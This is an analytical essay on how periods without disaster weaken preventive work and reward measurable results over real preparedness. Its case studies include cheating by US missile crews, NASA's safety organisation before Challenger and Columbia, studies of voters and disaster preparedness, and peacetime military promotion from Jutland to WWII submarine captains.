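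Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. The Air Force removed nine of the wing's leaders, and the wing commander resigned. Investigators found no evidence that these leaders had taken part in the cheating, but the Observer-Reporter quotes the investigators' conclusion that leadership had sent "conflicting messages" by demanding high scores while "tacitly condoning" some rule-bending. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* reports that the investigators found fault far up the chain of command, but that nobody above the wing was punished.

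At the briefing, reporters pointed out that if a force-wide culture of perfection had caused the cheating, it should also have appeared at the other two missile bases. Wilson replied that the evidence did not lead to other bases, and that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its centre. Investigators had questioned crews at the other bases but had not searched their phones, and phones had exposed the cheating at Malmstrom. The lack of findings at the other bases is therefore only weak evidence that crews there did not cheat.

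A similar case in the Navy makes it harder to blame everything on four individuals. At about the same time, sailors at a nuclear training unit in Charleston cheated on an exam for an advanced qualification that they needed to become chief petty officers. The independent review found that the two incidents had much in common. In both, a test of whether someone could do a task had become what the reviewers called a career-defining event. Holmstrom and Milgrom had described the same temptation in 1991, citing a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

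Wilson said that the cheating never endangered the missiles, and nothing in the public findings contradicts him. The pressure that led to the cheating may have harmed prevention more. He described a "marked fear of failure" that kept airmen from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. An officer who admits he doesn't understand a procedure gives the squadron a chance to fix the problem, but at Malmstrom he would also have risked his career.

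### When inspection became the mission

Fear of a bad mark also shaped how whole units worked. The independent review concluded that in the nuclear forces "inspection is the mission". In 2013 the missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and related exercises. A missile maintenance unit on the Pacific coast recorded 100 inspections by outside agencies in a year. At some small units in Europe, inspectors outnumbered the people doing the work they inspected.

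A unit could fail these inspections over minor faults with little bearing on the mission, which could damage its commander's career. The review's clearest example is the Personnel Reliability Program, which checks whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense had already dropped most of the program's excessive record-keeping requirements, but the reviewers found no commander who had told staff to stop following them. Most commanders admitted that they kept the practices as a defence against inspectors, rather than to learn about their people.

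Other figures falsely reassured senior leaders. Briefing charts showed units at 100% of their authorised strength, but one typical unit had only 40% of the experienced technicians and supervisors it was supposed to have, and 140% of the apprentices. Staff worked longer hours to cover the gaps and keep the missiles on alert, so the alert figures looked fine too.

The reviewers relied on visits, interviews and their own experience, so their claim that the pursuit of perfection had raised the overall risk to the mission is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) also found a culture of excessive inspections and too few opportunities for promotion in the nuclear career field, and said that the Air Force had blurred the line between accountability and perfection. More than three years after the Minot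 incident, the Defense Science Board had already recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*). Asked about the board's study, an Air Force general called the morale of missile crews "exceedingly good" but conceded that the reliability program was "overly bureaucratic" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *A Healthy Crew*).

### What the Air Force changed

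Wilson announced that the monthly tests would become pass or fail, with no other score kept. In the multitask model, this still checks that officers know enough but removes the reward for the last ten points. He also planned to replace constant testing with a 17-month cycle like the aircrews', combining written tests, a simulator session and observation of a real alert tour. When a reporter asked how anyone could evaluate officers in the field without launching a missile, he said an evaluator can watch the judgements crews make every day, and the simulator could cover emergencies.

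The independent reviewers also proposed that missile officers should need a set amount of crew experience before they could become crew commanders and then instructors. A B-52 co-pilot needed 600 flying hours and at least 60 flights in the bomber to become an aircraft commander, so ambitious pilots tried to fly more, while ambitious missile officers tried to spend less time on alert. Hours on alert are also easy to count, and a quiet shift does not prove good judgement, but this measure at least rewards people for staying in the job.

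The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) that by May 2021 the Department of Defense had closed 165 of the 247 actions it had drawn from the 2014 reviews. For many of the actions concerning the forces that guard nuclear weapons, the department measured progress with surveys of morale and working conditions. GAO judged those data unreliable because of entry errors, missing data and low response rates. The department could therefore count completed actions far more easily than it could tell whether they had worked. It also had no settled way to monitor long-standing problems.

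GAO (2025) examined the missile force's move from the ageing Minuteman III missile to its replacement, Sentinel, and found gaps in the training and staffing of security forces. In February 2026 GAO described Sentinel as years behind schedule and far more expensive than expected. These audits cover the new missile and the people who will guard it. They do not show whether a launch officer's career now depends less on what examiners can measure.

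## How quiet periods take money and standing away from safety staff

Senior managers decide how many people do preventive work, how much money they get and whether they can stop other people's projects. After ten years without an accident, a maintenance chief who asks for more money has little recent evidence to support the request. A manager who cuts the maintenance budget will usually see no harm for some time, and may well see output improve.

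### Four loops

Repenning and Sterman's model explains both the improvement and what follows it. It starts with a manager whose team is producing less than its target. The manager can press people to work longer, which Repenning and Sterman call the "work harder" loop. This can mean overtime, tougher targets or closer attention from senior managers. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines on the factory floor.

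The manager can instead have people spend time on maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects. This "work smarter" loop raises capability (output per hour worked), but only slowly, and some attempts fail.

Once people can't work any more hours, they save time by skipping maintenance or not documenting their work. This "shortcuts" loop closes the gap quickly, because machines seldom break down on the day someone misses a service.

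The "reinvestment" loop strengthens whichever habit the team already has. A team with rising capability meets its targets with time to spare, which it can use for further improvement. If capability is falling, the team misses its targets, comes under more pressure and has even less time for maintenance.

An invented example shows how the loops work together. Suppose each worker spends 32 hours a week on production and 8 on maintenance, and makes 10 units an hour, or 320 a week. The manager halves maintenance, so production rises to 36 hours and output to 360 units. If capability then declines by 2% a month, output stays above 320 for five months, drops just below it in the sixth and is about 282 after a year. Repenning and Sterman call the early months a "grace period". A manager who moves on in the fifth month leaves with a better record than one who kept up the maintenance.

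The successor inherits the decline. Restoring the full 8 hours of maintenance would stop it but immediately cut output to about 251 units, and output would recover only as capability did. Pressing people to skip the remaining maintenance would instead raise output that same week. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

### Why managers stay in the trap

When pressure seems to work, a manager who suspected the staff of laziness has what looks like proof, even if staff took most of the extra hours from maintenance. If he later discovers that they have been skipping maintenance, he concludes he can't trust them and watches them more closely. Repenning and Sterman call this a "self-confirming attribution error". Even a good, experienced manager can make it if he can't see how people spend their time.

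Staff make the situation worse by hiding problems. In all the organisations studied, engineers routinely kept serious design faults to themselves for fear of retribution. At one firm they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's defect would come to light first. Anyone who raised an objection there took a personal risk.

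Organisations then make these habits permanent by promoting the people who rescue troubled projects. Those people end up controlling the maintenance budget, and they have learned from their own careers that effort in a crisis works.

### What the case studies can show

Repenning and Sterman's simulations show that their assumptions are enough to produce a grace period followed by decline. The simulations don't measure how often real firms behave this way, so Repenning and Sterman rely on case studies of firms that they didn't choose at random.

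Repenning and Sterman's most useful evidence comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 the company found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. They trace the problem to cost-cutting of the kind that followed the 1973 oil crisis. A plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so a maintenance manager with less money can cut only planned maintenance, training and upgrades. Equipment then breaks down more often, and mechanics have less time for planned work because they are busy with repairs.

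Du Pont turned a model of this process into a role-playing game, in which staff could go through several months of a plant's decline or recovery in a few hours. At plants that adopted the programme, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that did not. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% at the plants that adopted it and rose by 7% at the others. The comparison supports the model, although plants with keener managers may have been quicker to join.

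A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. Average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

The programme at Du Pont succeeded, but one member of the team had predicted that once problems became rarer, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Corporate cost-cutting then reduced staff across the company and limited the programme's expansion.

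All of this concerns equipment that breaks down often. A plant that neglects its pumps will have worse figures within a year or two, and a manager who investigates can work out why. If the plant instead neglects an emergency cooling system it has never needed, output may never fall, and the neglect can go without consequences for longer than anyone's career.

### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) described how this hidden loss of protection builds up. He pictured people at work as moving around within three limits. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business. Beyond the second, the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third, work is no longer safe. Management pushes staff away from the financial limit, and staff move away from the workload limit by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both movements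 tend to bring them closer to the limit of safe work.

Organisations often can't tell how close they are to an accident. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause an accident, but this also means nothing visible happens when somebody lets a layer lapse. For example, if three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, all three will fail together once in a million demands. Removing one safeguard raises that to once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in risk, but the plant will probably still have no accidents.

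How far one person can safely relax precautions depends on which precautions others have already relaxed. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, berths, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule. People in different departments made them to save time or money, and none of these people could see how their decisions combined.

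The psychologist James Reason made a related argument in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). After an accident, an organisation spends more on protection. If a quiet period follows, people gradually stop worrying, and managers trade some of that protection for output until another accident renews their concern.

Both accounts draw heavily on accidents, which biases the evidence. Investigators usually find drift when they look for it after a disaster, but they seldom look as hard at companies that haven't had one. If drift is just as common at those companies, it is a weak predictor of accidents.

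Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning offer one reason why neglect so often goes unpunished. *Making the Numbers?* models firms that sacrifice long-term investment to meet short-term earnings targets. A firm whose capability is above a certain threshold can cut investment for a while and recover with little lasting damage, but the same cut can start a self-reinforcing decline in a firm below it. Most managers who cut investment will therefore do well, and others will learn from their example, while a few firms collapse. The model covers commercial failures, but a safety department could plausibly have a similar threshold, which it might cross when the last person who understands a system leaves.

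Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could prevent drift towards unsafe operation for long, because they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. He also thought that a separate safety organisation would become obsolete where regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, because line managers would weigh safety in their ordinary decisions. NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle shows the danger of leaving safety to the managers responsible for the schedule.

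### NASA before Challenger

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners had realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference the evening before the launch, when managers and engineers from NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed whether to go ahead.

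NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on this work for the shuttle, and another spent 10%. The field centres had many more safety staff, but those staff lacked independence. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. At the Kennedy centre, most safety units reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight.

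NASA had reduced safety work on the shuttle because the programme seemed to be doing well. It declared the shuttle "operational" in late 1982, after four test flights. The Marshall centre then lost safety staff and headquarters reorganised its own, apparently because managers thought routine flights would need less checking. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 had already lapsed. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring its centres to report many safety problems and trends to shuttle programme managers. The safety director at the Johnson centre submitted that change himself, and later said the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational.

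The flight record gave little support for this confidence. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, a record of that length can exclude only a risk above about 12% per flight.

NASA had found O-ring damage or leakage in the booster's main joints only once in the first nine shuttle flights, but from the tenth flight onwards it affected more than half of them. Nobody put the data together before the Challenger accident. Marshall's head of reliability and quality said afterwards that the trend "just jumps off the page" once the data are put together.

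Instead, the commissioners found that NASA and Thiokol had come to regard the seal problems as "an acceptable flight risk" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). On a 1985 flight, the main O-ring in a related joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although reviewers had expected at most 0.070. The backup ring eroded by eight times the expected maximum. Marshall recorded a formal constraint on the next six launches but didn't tell the programme's managers.

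The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalisation of deviance". People notice a departure from the standard and judge it tolerable, and when nothing bad happens they treat it as the new standard. At NASA, every shuttle flight that returned with a damaged O-ring was a near miss, but managers took the safe return as evidence that the joint could withstand the damage.

The Rogers Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation might have prevented the accident. This is hard to establish for the launch decision, because Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in the telephone meeting and managers overruled them. Another objector without authority might have changed nothing. The argument is stronger for the two preceding years, when spotting the trend was the safety staff's job. The commissioners knew how the flight had ended when they judged all this,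 but anyone at NASA could have collected the staffing figures and reporting lines in 1985, before the accident.

### NASA before Columbia

Seventeen years later, foam from *Columbia*'s fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the crew of seven died on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety staff had failed to assess anomalies properly and had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, and officials told it that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

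After *Challenger*, the Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office within months, under an associate administrator, but did not give him that authority. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. In 1990 congressional auditors said that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", and recommended funding all its safety staff centrally. NASA had still not done so when *Columbia* was lost.

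NASA's workforce fell by 25% in the 1990s, according to Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia*. In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, along with much of the responsibility for safety. It also dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspection points. An outside safety panel reviewed the contract that November and found no unacceptable new risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force reported that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

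This history fits Reason's pattern only in part. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after an accident and then let it weaken. But NASA never fixed the faulty funding arrangement, so the quiet years can't have weakened it.

Safety staff lacked standing as well as money. Human Factors 101 notes that during *Columbia*'s flight, managers expected engineers to prove that the foam strike had made the shuttle unsafe, instead of asking for proof that it was safe. This burden of proof favours continuing whenever the evidence is unclear, and it matters most for staff who need a manager's permission to gather more.

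The 2002 task force had proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, so that the office could block a launch by withholding its approval. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent office needed the power to stop launch preparations. An office can hold this power without a large budget or staff. But the power would have been of limited use to an office that had accepted foam strikes for years.

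### What voters reward

The White House and Congress set NASA's budget. In *History As Cause*, a chapter of its report, the Columbia board told them to recognise that their decisions had contributed to the accident. Voters also have to decide whether to reward politicians for a disaster that didn't happen.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with support for the president's party in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions at each election. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief.

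Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Even at the top of the estimate's 95% range, an increase in preparedness spending would have less than a sixth of the effect of the same percentage increase in relief spending.

Preparedness was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. The savings continue, though interest and wear make them worth about a third less in each later cycle, and they total about $15. The single-cycle estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly $1.60 to $13, and the next project would probably achieve less than the average one. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

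Healy and Malhotra's further tests leave open whether voters ignore prevention or simply prefer money they receive themselves. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, and most preparedness spending also pays for shared goods. The estimate for preparedness money paid directly to individuals is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

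Voters might also have good reasons to withhold credit. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which voters are fully rational but politicians know more about their own motives than voters do. The voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. For example, if voters can't tell whether a town needs a flood wall or the mayor wants to enrich a builder, a large request for money may make them suspicious. Safety managers can face the same doubt, because a bigger safety budget also gives them a bigger department.

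Later research suggests that voters are more willing to pay for prevention than politicians think. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) found strong majority support for prevention in surveys, even when people heard opposing arguments or when prevention meant higher taxes or less disaster relief. The paper also compared the surveys with election results, which suggested that people vote accordingly. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, similarly concludes that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness.

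These findings don't necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra. Survey respondents answer direct questions about prevention, whereas voters in most elections may never hear that the government strengthened a levee. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) supports this explanation. It found that opposition came from missing information or misconceptions, not from a lack of experience with disasters.

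If so, someone has to explain what the money is for. A researcher on the 2026 paper said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely when the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain the losses it would prevent. Inside an organisation, safety staff usually have to give that explanation, so they need enough standing to be heard before the budget is settled.

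## Who rises in a military during long peace

The officers an army or navy promotes in peacetime will be in command when the next war starts. Their preventive work includes training realistically, testing weapons and reporting faults.

Critics of peacetime promotion often say that, with no battles to judge by, a service promotes officers for seniority, tidy units, complete paperwork and a record free of mishaps. When war comes, they say, many of these officers prove unsuited to command, and the service has to replace them within months. Time magazine, for example, argued that the US Navy's promotion system penalised the originality and quick thinking that commanders need in war.

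Wartime dismissals alone can't prove that peacetime promotion picks the wrong officers, because an officer with tidy paperwork may also fight well. A critic would need to show that officers who did well by peacetime standards did worse in battle, and that another method available at the time would have chosen better ones.

### The Royal Navy at Jutland

After defeating a French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, the Royal Navy did not fight a comparable battle until 31 May 1916, when it met the German fleet off Jutland in the North Sea. The British had more ships than the Germans but also lost more, and the German fleet got home. In *The Rules of the Game*, the historian Andrew Gordon traced this disappointing result to habits the navy had formed during the long peace.

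Gordon contrasts "regulators", who relied on rules, signals and central control, with "ratcatchers", who acted on their own judgement and cared mainly about beating the enemy. In a review of the book, the Australian brigadier James Davis quotes Gordon's charge that "the vested interests of process" had deprived the navy of a clear understanding of its real product, fighting power.

In *Book Review*, an essay on Gordon's work, Captain Dale Rielage explains how peacetime drills favoured the regulators. New visual signals introduced after the Napoleonic Wars let an admiral direct every ship in his fleet. They worked well in exercises, where an officer who obeyed each signal promptly looked competent. In battle, smoke would hide the flags, gunfire would bring down masts and kill signalmen, and there would be too many messages to handle. Admiral George Tryon tried to train captains to follow the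 movements of his flagship instead. After he died in a collision at sea in 1893, his critics blamed his methods, unfairly in Rielage's view, and reform stalled for decades.

Gordon ends with 28 observations, two of which directly concern promotion. One is that "every proven military incompetent has previously displayed attributes which his superiors rewarded". This is true but proves little, since superiors had also promoted every competent commander, perhaps for the same attributes. More usefully, Gordon thinks peacetime favours basic skills over advanced ones because they are easier to teach and measure, and more agreeable to superiors. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same shift towards whatever an employer can measure.

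Two naval historians challenged this account in comments on Rielage's essay. Steven Wills pointed out that the navy had adopted oil fuel, turbines, wireless and centrally directed gunnery, which a service stuck in its habits would be unlikely to do. He attributed the disappointments at Jutland to bad shells and poor tactical doctrine. John Kuehn regarded the battle as an operational victory for the British, but agreed that the navy had serious cultural problems, which he thought showed more clearly in its record between the wars and in the Second World War.

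The worst British losses also weaken the case for simply preferring ratcatchers. About 3,300 men died in battlecruisers whose crews had bypassed safety measures meant to stop a turret fire from reaching the ammunition magazine below. Wills says that no magazine exploded when these measures were in place. An anonymous comment on Rielage's essay says that superiors judged ships on how fast they could fire, so captains let crews disable the protective doors. If the comment is right, captains gave up a preventive measure to improve a result that could be measured. Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruiser fleet, was closer to Gordon's ratcatchers than to his regulators, and a regulator might have kept the doors shut.

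### Marshall's removal board

George Marshall became the US Army's chief of staff on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. The Army had been promoting officers below the rank of general by seniority, with almost no selection. It had also kept so many officers from the First World War that some 4,200 of them, almost a third of the regular officer corps, were within a few years of each other in age. In 1940 more than 1,000 officers with the age and service of a lieutenant colonel were still captains.

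Removing a weak officer was almost as hard as promoting a good one early. *Officer Selection, Promotion, and Rejection*, a chapter of the Army's official history, describes a removal procedure that involved five boards, the Secretary of War and the President. Marshall told Congress that a case took between six months and a year and a half, and that outside pressure could then delay the final decision by another six months. From 1936 to 1940 the Army, which had about 14,000 regular officers, provisionally classed 61 of them as unfit, then restored 24 to duty and removed 37.

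In August 1940 Marshall's personnel staff proposed replacing this procedure with a single board of generals, and a bill to do so became law on 29 July 1941. Marshall's predecessor, Malin Craig, came out of retirement to lead the board. Members were instructed not to let a long and successful career offset a failure in 1940 or 1941, because "the measure must be today's performance". Friends of the officers and members of Congress wrote in protest, but the board's recommendations met little effective opposition.

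| Officers | Period | Removed | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Army | 1936–40 | 37 | about 0.3% |
| Regular Army | June–November 1941 | 195 | 1.3% |
| National Guard | June–November 1941 | 127 | about 0.75% |
| Reserve, on active duty | June–November 1941 | 142 | about 0.25% |

Defense Media Network's *Gen. George C. Marshall Eliminates the "Dead Wood"* also gives the figure of 195 for the board's first six months, but adds that the Army ultimately forced 500 colonels into retirement. The two totals cover different groups, since only 31 of the 195 were colonels and 117 were lieutenant colonels. If the larger figure is right, most of the 500 must have left after November 1941 or under separate rules, such as age limits. The board may not have removed all 195 either, because the count starts in June and the board had no legal basis until the end of July.

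The removals show that the peacetime Army kept officers it did not want in a war. Marshall told Congress that an army could bear "personal deficiencies" in normal times without fatal consequences. The removals came before the United States entered the war, so they were not based on how the officers had performed in it. Marshall was mainly worried about age and stamina. He had seen 27 American divisions fight in the First World War, and recalled that more field officers lost their posts for physical reasons than for any other.

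He also thought that many older officers could do a different job. By the spring of 1942, 83% of the officers assigned to the regional commands at home were over the age for service with troops. The Army had judged them unsuited to leading men in the field, but not to all military work.

### Submarine captains and their torpedoes

The American submarine force comes closest to fitting the familiar complaint about peacetime promotion. Its captains went to war in December 1941 with peacetime habits, sank fewer ships than their superiors expected, and began to lose their commands within weeks.

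A retired submariner, writing for the Naval Submarine League, a society of veterans and supporters, says that money was short in peacetime, so boats went to sea less often and captains competed largely on how they, their crews and their boats looked. Many took charge of every task themselves to make sure it looked good, and then exhausted themselves on war patrols. Captain Mike Sellers recalled that the typical peacetime captain double-checked everything, followed the same training procedures year after year and "didn't 'rock the boat'", because a failure could prevent his promotion.

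The same caution kept officers from reporting faults. One type of diesel engine rarely ran for five hours without breaking down. According to the article, the peacetime letters and logs about it contain much evidence of trouble, but the letters mostly praise the engine's compact design. The article concludes that officers did not want to risk their promotion by criticising equipment. These documents are better evidence than veterans' memories of one another, because they were written before anyone knew how the engines would perform in war.

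Thomas Withers, who took command of the Pacific submarines in January 1941, later told the U.S. Naval Institute that safety precautions required by the high command had made their training inadequate. Submarines seldom dived below 100 feet, and went to their test depth of 250 to 300 feet only once every two or three years. Withers suspended the peacetime competition rules and ordered every boat to reach test depth at least once on each trip out of Pearl Harbor. These dives exposed weak pipes and fittings, which crews could repair before the war.

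Some of Withers's training may have encouraged caution, however. To convince sceptical crews that aircraft could find them, he had planes drop small firecracker bombs on submerged submarines. According to the Naval Submarine League article, captains then went to war with an exaggerated fear of aircraft. Withers also wanted to avoid heavy losses early on, so before each patrol he warned captains against rashness and told them not to hesitate to return if their boat was damaged. A captain who broke off an attack could have been doing what Withers had asked.

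Historians disagree about how many captains the Navy replaced. Clay Blair, whose 1975 book *Silent Victory* shaped the popular view, wrote that the three submarine commands relieved about 40 of 135 in 1942, most of them for failing to produce results. In *The First Skipper Problem*, Captain Michael Junge compared patrol records with later assignments and could confirm only 29 reliefs for cause among 131 captains (22%), the same number Blair had clearly identified.

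| Reason for relief | Captains |
|---|---|
| Poor patrols | 14 |
| Physical or mental health | 10 |
| Bad planning or bad luck | 3 |
| Not recorded | 2 |

Five of the 14 captains relieved for poor patrols later commanded submarines again. Junge also notes that four of the 14 received the Navy Cross for those patrols, and treats the medal as evidence that they had fought well. Withers's article weakens that argument, because the Navy Cross was the only medal available at the time and he admitted that some early awards went to performances that would not have earned one later.

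Captains could also fail because their torpedoes ran too deep and had unreliable magnetic exploders. When captains complained, senior commanders tended to blame crews for poor aim or maintenance. Vice-Admiral Robert Rice, a successful wartime captain, had "no doubt" that bad torpedoes were the main reason for the early captains' poor results, although he also thought he had been too old for the job at over 40.

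Junge's figures for the most active patrols, those with at least ten attacks, fit this explanation. The three such patrols in 1942 made 35 attacks and sank 13 ships, or 0.37 ships per attack. The 11 in 1944 made 120 attacks and sank 65 ships, or 0.54 per attack. By then the Navy had corrected the main torpedo faults, but captains had also gained experience and radar, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

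Many of the captains can be excused because their torpedoes were defective, but the peacetime Navy cannot. According to Sellers, peacetime captains never saw one of their live torpedoes hit and explode, even against a dummy target. More test firings might have exposed the faults before the war. An organisation that discouraged criticism of its equipment and seldom tested it realistically could send capable captains to sea with defective torpedoes.

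### What removals can prove

Luck also affected who lost a command. Junge counts almost 200 submarine patrols in the first year of the war, 76 of which made no attack. If every captain had faced the same 38% chance of a patrol without an attack, about one in seven would have had two in a row. Commander Donald McGregor lost command of his submarine after two patrols without an attack, and later retired as a rear admiral.

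Dudley Morton's career shows how far superiors could disagree about an officer. In 1942 his division commander relieved him because his submarine, *Dolphin*, was filthy and he seemed unable to fix it. A senior officer who knew him largely through Naval Academy football helped him get another command. In *Wahoo*, Morton became one of the most successful submarine captains of the war. Marvin Kennedy, his predecessor in *Wahoo*, was removed for lacking aggression but later won a Silver Star commanding a destroyer. Anyone counting removals as failures of peacetime selection would include both men, though both did well in their next ship.

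The number of submarine captains relieved of command fell from 29 in 1942 to 18 in 1943 and 8 in 1944. The decline could mean that peacetime selection had produced an unusually weak group, but better torpedoes, more targets and more experience would also have reduced the number.

A stronger test would compare these captains with commanders chosen in another way. *The Divisional Commander in the U.S. Army in World War II* (Rawson, 2011) examines the generals who led American divisions in Normandy in June and July 1944. By then Marshall had spent years promoting officers ahead of their seniors and replacing weak commanders. Even so, four of the 20 generals who took divisions into combat lost their commands within seven weeks, as did one of the replacements. That is about one in five, close to the share of submarine captains relieved in 1942.

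The jobs were too different for the match to mean much on its own. But a 20% removal rate does not prove that peacetime selection failed, because selection during mobilisation and war did no better on this crude measure. Rawson argues that the Army's method, which relied on efficiency ratings and personal networks, succeeded 75% of the time. Many of those ratings came from peacetime service, so they apparently contained some useful information. Nobody knows how the officers the Army passed over would have done, because they never led those divisions.

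### How commanders judged each other in three wars

Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, offers more systematic evidence on whether war sorts good commanders from bad. In his theory, a senior commander can't watch every subordinate and has to rely on what they report about one another. They may tell the truth, but they may also blame a colleague for a defeat or try to take his job. The harder it is to dismiss someone, the longer a commander will keep an officer who seems incompetent. Marshall's predecessors had to go through five boards to dismiss an officer.

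Wagstaff tested the theory on American generals in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. For Korea, he measured each division's monthly performance by dividing the number of soldiers declared dead by the number recorded as killed in action. The ratio tends to rise when a division retreats in disorder and can't recover its casualties. The measure agrees with historians' accounts of many battles, but not all. For example, the 24th Infantry Division had one of the best ratios in the data in July 1950, when it suffered a series of disasters.

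While Douglas MacArthur commanded in Korea, generals who had served on his staff kept their divisions regardless of how those divisions performed. After his dismissal, the same connection made removal more likely. Poor performance also seemed to predict removal after he left, but the effect disappeared once Wagstaff controlled for ties to MacArthur. The direction of the finding is credible, but its size is not, because only two division commanders lost their posts under MacArthur and four under his successor, Matthew Ridgway.

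In Vietnam, commanders of poorly performing divisions were more likely to lose their posts, especially before 1970. This surprised Wagstaff, because critics often say the Army there judged officers by misleading counts of enemy dead. Yet he found no clear sign in either Korea or Vietnam that a division improved after getting a new commander. He compared divisions that had changed commanders with struggling divisions that had kept theirs, because a unit that has just had an unusually bad month will probably do better the next month anyway.

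Wagstaff found that even with monthly casualty figures, generals could protect their friends, and replacing a commander didn't reliably help. These results undermine the idea that battle clearly shows how good commanders are. He does not compare wartime commanders with the peacetime records that got them promoted.

### A protected path for new skills

If war is an unreliable test of officers and comes too late, a service has to change whom it promotes before war starts. The political scientist Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that peacetime innovation depends on a new route to promotion. Respected senior officers with conventional careers have to create posts in which younger officers can practise a new way of fighting and still reach the highest ranks. This is slow because those younger officers take about a generation to become admirals or generals.

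His best-known example is American naval aviation. William Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took charge of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, so other officers could not easily dismiss him as an enthusiast. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for officers with aviation qualifications. A young pilot could now expect to command a major warship, the usual route to admiral. Established officers wanted these posts too, and both Ernest King and William Halsey learned to fly in middle age.

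The Navy only had to make sure that learning to fly did not end an officer's career, without deciding in advance which pilot would be a brilliant commander. The same approach could protect officers who specialise in testing weapons or in realistic training, whose work may otherwise not lead to promotion.

One risk of protection is that a service may be protecting a bad idea. Moffett also championed large rigid airships, and he died in 1933 when one of them, *Akron*, crashed off New Jersey. Officers who were not aviators could also use carriers well. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser commander with a conventional career, commanded two of the three American carriers in the victory at Midway in 1942, after Halsey fell ill.

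### Giving combat experience more weight

In *Promotion System in the Army* (2010), G. D. Bakshi, a retired major general, complained that superiors at peaceful stations in the Indian Army rated nearly everyone above average, and that smart appearance, event management and hospitality had become the only measurable signs of performance. He wrote that officers serving in Kashmir or the north-east, where much more could go wrong, were then losing promotions to colleagues with comfortable postings. He gives no promotion figures, so it is hard to judge how common this was.

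Bakshi wanted to promote majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels faster if they had performed excellently on the battlefield, but to limit this to fewer than 10% of officers. He also wanted to give more weight to results on important courses and to the psychological tests candidates take on entry, and to curb inflated reports. He argued that ambitious officers would volunteer for combat service if it helped their careers.

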